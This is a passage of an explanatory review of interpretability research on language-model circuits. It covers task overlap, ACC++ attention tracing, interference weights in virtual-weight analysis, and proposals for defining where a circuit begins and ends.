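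There is some evidence that roles recur. Patel and colleagues' automatic labels nearly always included a group for the intermediate state or country, although the features in the group were different for Texas and California. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) similarly reports that a model can keep using the same algorithm during training while the size of its circuit fluctuates considerably. But a role described vaguely enough, such as "something that helps with the answer", recurs on every prompt. A claim about roles therefore needs a test, such as swapping the features that fill the role and checking that the answer changes to match.

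### Whether overlap is how models generalise

Li and Subramani also suggest that overlap between tasks may reflect a strength of the model rather than a flaw in the method. A model that learned a few general operations, such as finding an earlier word and copying it, could combine them on tasks it had never seen, whereas a model with a separate circuit for every task could do only the tasks it was trained on. Induction heads fit this description, since they work on random tokens. On this reading, researchers should study the shared core for its own sake and stop expecting each task to have its own circuit.

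The overlap alone is only weak evidence for this reading. Addition and science questions share MLP blocks, but each block contains thousands of neurons, and the two tasks may use different ones. The low overlap between neuron circuits suggests that they often do. Earlier researchers took shared heads as a sign of a shared algorithm, as when they found that 78% of the heads in GPT-2 Medium's "Mary" circuit also served a task about coloured objects. Li and Subramani's results show why that inference needs a further check on unrelated tasks.

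Connections between nodes (edges) may separate tasks better than the nodes do. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared circuits made of edges in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. Arithmetic circuits were similar whether the expression was written in digits or in words. The circuit was different when the prompt asked the model to spell out the same expression instead of calculating it. Circuits for arithmetic and grammar were largely separate, even when the researchers designed the tasks to be alike by basing them on the structure of expressions and sentences.

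Kisako and colleagues used the same method, EAP-IG, and two of the same models as Li and Subramani, so the difference between their results needs explaining. Suppose two tasks both use blocks P and Q, but Q takes its input from P in one task and directly from the prompt in the other. The two circuits then have the same nodes but different edges. If this happens in real models, it supports the view that a circuit's connections carry information that a list of its parts leaves out. But the two studies also used different tasks, and neither compared nodes with edges on the same tasks, which would be an easy experiment.

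### Families of prompts

A task may instead have a handful of circuits, each covering one family of prompts. Finding these families requires many traces that show why attention heads attend where they do, because much of the "Mary" computation happens in attention. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, ICML, 2026) introduced ACC++, which produces such a trace from a single run, without a replacement model or a second prompt.

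The method starts from $W_{QK}$, the matrix behind a head's attention scores. Any matrix can be split into pairs of directions, so the score for a query stream $x_q$ and a key stream $x_k$ is

$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{r} (x_q \cdot u_r)\,\sigma_r\,(v_r \cdot x_k).$$

For each pair $(u_r, v_r)$, the head responds when the query has a component along $u_r$ and the key has a component along $v_r$. Because the residual stream is a sum, Franco and colleagues can separate what each earlier part of the model wrote along each direction. They call each contribution a *signal*, rank the signals by their effect on attention, and remove them in order until the head's attention to the position drops below a threshold. They record the removed signals as edges, then repeat the process for the heads that sent those signals.

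A signal matters only if it favours one position over the others. Suppose a head scores two positions 3 and 1, which gives the first one 88% of its attention. Removing a signal that added 2.5 to the first score changes the scores to 0.5 and 1, and the first position's share falls to 38%. If the signal had added 2.5 to both scores, removing it would change nothing. An earlier version of the method did not account for this comparison between positions and included many unnecessary signals. On the "Mary" task in GPT-2 small, ACC++ reduced the average trace from 639 edges to 154.

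The researchers traced "Mary" prompts in both name orders and 15 wordings, then grouped the traces by how many signals they shared. In GPT-2 small, the traces split cleanly into two families, one for each name order, with no clear grouping by wording. In Pythia-160M, they formed more and smaller families, which followed the wording. So the same task can produce different families in different models, and the prompts had to be traced to find out which differences between them mattered.

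Both families in GPT-2 small use the same name mover, head 9 in layer 9, but it receives different signals in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the recipient is the second name. Four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the name mover uses that mark to find it. This can't work when the recipient comes first, so the name mover relies on more general signals about repetition and parallel structure. A circuit averaged over both orders would contain the name mover and the parts that feed it in either case, but would not describe either family accurately. Chen and colleagues' search found the same split between name orders after they banned three key edges.

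Franco and colleagues got a similar result across languages. In mGPT, a multilingual model, traces grouped first by name order and then by language, though Spanish and Portuguese mixed more than the other languages. The model reused its heads across languages but often sent language-specific signals between them. This is the same trade-off as in the thousand-prompt study, where prompts that looked alike with coarse nodes looked different with finer ones.

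The labels on the signals are tentative. A language model wrote them, and the researchers tested only whether a label fitted a signal's strongest examples better than random ones. By that standard, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, but only 31% of those in the larger Gemma 2 2B. The families don't depend on the labels, since the researchers grouped the traces by the signals themselves.

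ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused an MLP to send a signal. On the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B, it shows a head in layer 18 attending to "Dallas" based on geographic associations and moving "Austin" from there to the last position. The attribution graph for the same model and question instead goes through "Texas", a step that the swap with "California" supported. The two accounts may be compatible, because an MLP could turn "Texas" into "Austin" at the "Dallas" position before the head moves it. But the ACC++ trace leaves out the step through "Texas", and the graph doesn't show why the head attended to "Dallas".

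### Reading circuits from the weights

Tracing more prompts can never rule out a surprise on the next one. The weights are fixed, so reading them could in principle give a circuit that holds everywhere. For features from a cross-layer transcoder, the part of a connection that doesn't depend on the prompt is the virtual weight along the residual stream,

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell} W^{s\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\Big) \cdot W^{t}_{\text{enc}},$$

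where the sum runs over the layers at which feature $s$ writes before feature $t$ reads.

However, a large virtual weight may be meaningless, because millions of features share a stream with far fewer dimensions and their directions overlap. If a feature for Korean text writes along $(1, 0)$ and a feature for baseball reads along $(0.8, 0.6)$, their virtual weight is 0.8, even if no text ever activates both. Connections that do nothing useful, or do harm, are called *interference weights*. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call them a central obstacle to moving from single examples to general circuits, and say that avoiding them was the main reason for studying attribution graphs.

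*Circuit Tracing* gives an example. Many of the strongest connections to a feature for saying the name of a game came from features with no clear relation to games. To filter these out, the researchers multiplied each virtual weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\; V_{st}.$$

The Korean and baseball features are never active together, so their corrected weight is zero. A true connection with a virtual weight of only 0.1 gets a corrected weight of 0.5 if the source's activation averages 5 when the target is active. After this correction, many more of the game feature's connections made sense.

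However, the correction has a serious flaw. If one feature always switches another off, the correction deletes the connection between them because they are never active together. For example, it could delete the connections through which features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. Some very small virtual weights also rank near the top of the corrected list, which means that their high ranking comes from the activity statistics, not the model's weights.

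### Addition as a general circuit

Interference is less of a problem when the analysis covers only one kind of prompt. For addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers who developed attribution graphs kept only the features that were active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums they had used to check labels. Most of the virtual weights between those features made sense without any correction.

The result is a general version of the 36 + 59 trace, with the same kinds of feature connected in the same order. Some lookup features also promote matching answers directly. In this case a single trace led to a general circuit, though that circuit is closer to a set of tables than to a rule. The model reached the answer by combining many pieces of partial information, and almost none of the features represented the complete answer until the last layers.

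This worked partly because addition is a clearly bounded task, whereas nobody can list every prompt on which a model might deceive someone. The virtual weights also leave out attention, which has to carry information about both numbers to the position where the model gives the answer.

### A one-layer model in full

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, tried to avoid restricting the prompts at all. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, fitted a transcoder to its MLP, and wrote out all of the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs, about 331 million in total.

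One example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to an output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make the model's predictions worse. It survives because other parts of the model push "utions" down so far that the extra push rarely has much effect.

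To find such weights systematically, the researchers measured how much each one changes the model's output probabilities, which they call its *effectiveness*:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big].$$

Here $a$ lists what the weight adds to each token's score on text $x$, and the variance is calculated using the model's probabilities, $p$. Suppose a weight adds 2 to the score of a single token. If the model gives that token a probability of 0.5, the effectiveness is 0.5. If the probability is 0.0001, the effectiveness is only 0.0002, because the token is still very unlikely after the increase. The researchers separately measured *helpfulness*, which is how much the model's average error rises when they remove the weight.

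The size of a weight was a poor guide to either measure. One feature, active on line breaks in code, depended on attention to earlier code, and negative weights from other blank characters kept it from being active on those characters. Its largest positive weights came from positions in the text, but a second route, through attention, cancelled them almost exactly, so the feature depended little on where a token was.

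Removing the 70% of weights with the lowest effectiveness raised the model's error by only 0.01, compared with a total of about 3.3. The most effective weights were all helpful, but between these two groups helpful and harmful weights were mixed, so no cut-off separated them. Too many useful weights also remained. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take an estimated 2.4% of the weights, about 8 million, which is nearly three times as many numbers as the original model has. Keeping 99% would take about 45 million.

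Turner and colleagues think better parts would help more than a better filter. Many of the 8 million weights may repeat one pattern, such as word endings in one language leading to word beginnings in the same language. A description in terms of languages or parts of speech could state that pattern once. This is plausible, but nobody has yet found such a description, even for this one-layer model. For now, researchers can read general circuits from weights in narrow domains, but not for a whole language model of any size.

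### Where a circuit begins and ends

Most researchers draw a circuit's boundary with a cut-off, such as keeping only nodes that rank in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts. When Li and Subramani raised the requirement from 50% of prompts to 85%, neuron reuse fell to almost zero. They ask whether a circuit should instead be a "soft" or "fuzzy" subgraph that varies with the input.

In the simplest fuzzy circuit, each node's degree of membership would be the share of prompts on which it matters. In the earlier example with three prompts, A and B would have a membership of 1, C of 0.67, and the rest of 0.33. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off but loses information about which nodes matter on the same prompts. P and Q would each get 0.5 if they mattered on the same half of the prompts, and also if they mattered on opposite halves. To distinguish these cases, a fuzzy circuit would need to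 include the combinations of nodes, or rules for which nodes matter on which prompts, and it would then start to resemble a set of families.

Sorting prompts into families also requires deciding how different two traces must be to count as separate. This is easy for GPT-2 small's two name orders but harder for Pythia's many small groups. With a strict enough standard, every prompt would be its own family.

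*Slouching Towards Interpretability*, a LessWrong post by CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), considers a more ambitious definition, in which a circuit is a set of parts that training selects together, so that they "live together, die together". Induction heads fit this definition well. A previous-token head and an induction head continue a repeated pattern only as a pair, so training would tend to strengthen both or neither. The definition also doesn't depend on anyone's choice of prompts. But the author came to doubt that it solves the problem, because its predictions change a great deal depending on what counts as a circuit and what counts as its environment. Another problem is that training would also select MLP blocks that every task needs, so the circuit might include most of the network.

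Researchers could compare these proposals by how well they predict new traces. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against explicit alternatives. For addition, the alternatives might be one fixed circuit, a few families, and a rule with slots. Researchers would fit each to traces of some sums, then use it to predict which nodes matter in others, including sums with new pairs of final digits. The fixed circuit should do badly on the new pairs. The rule with slots should predict that a feature for endings 4 and 7 affects the answer to 34 + 57 the same way the feature for 6 and 9 affected 36 + 59. Fuzzier descriptions have more parameters to adjust, so researchers have to test them on sums they didn't use for fitting.

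The training-based definition needs a different experiment. Researchers could disable one part of a supposed circuit, continue training the model, and track changes in the rest of the network. For example, if they keep a previous-token head disabled, the circuit's boundary is in the right place if the induction heads that depend on it fade or change function while unrelated heads stay the same, but not if half the network changes or nothing does.
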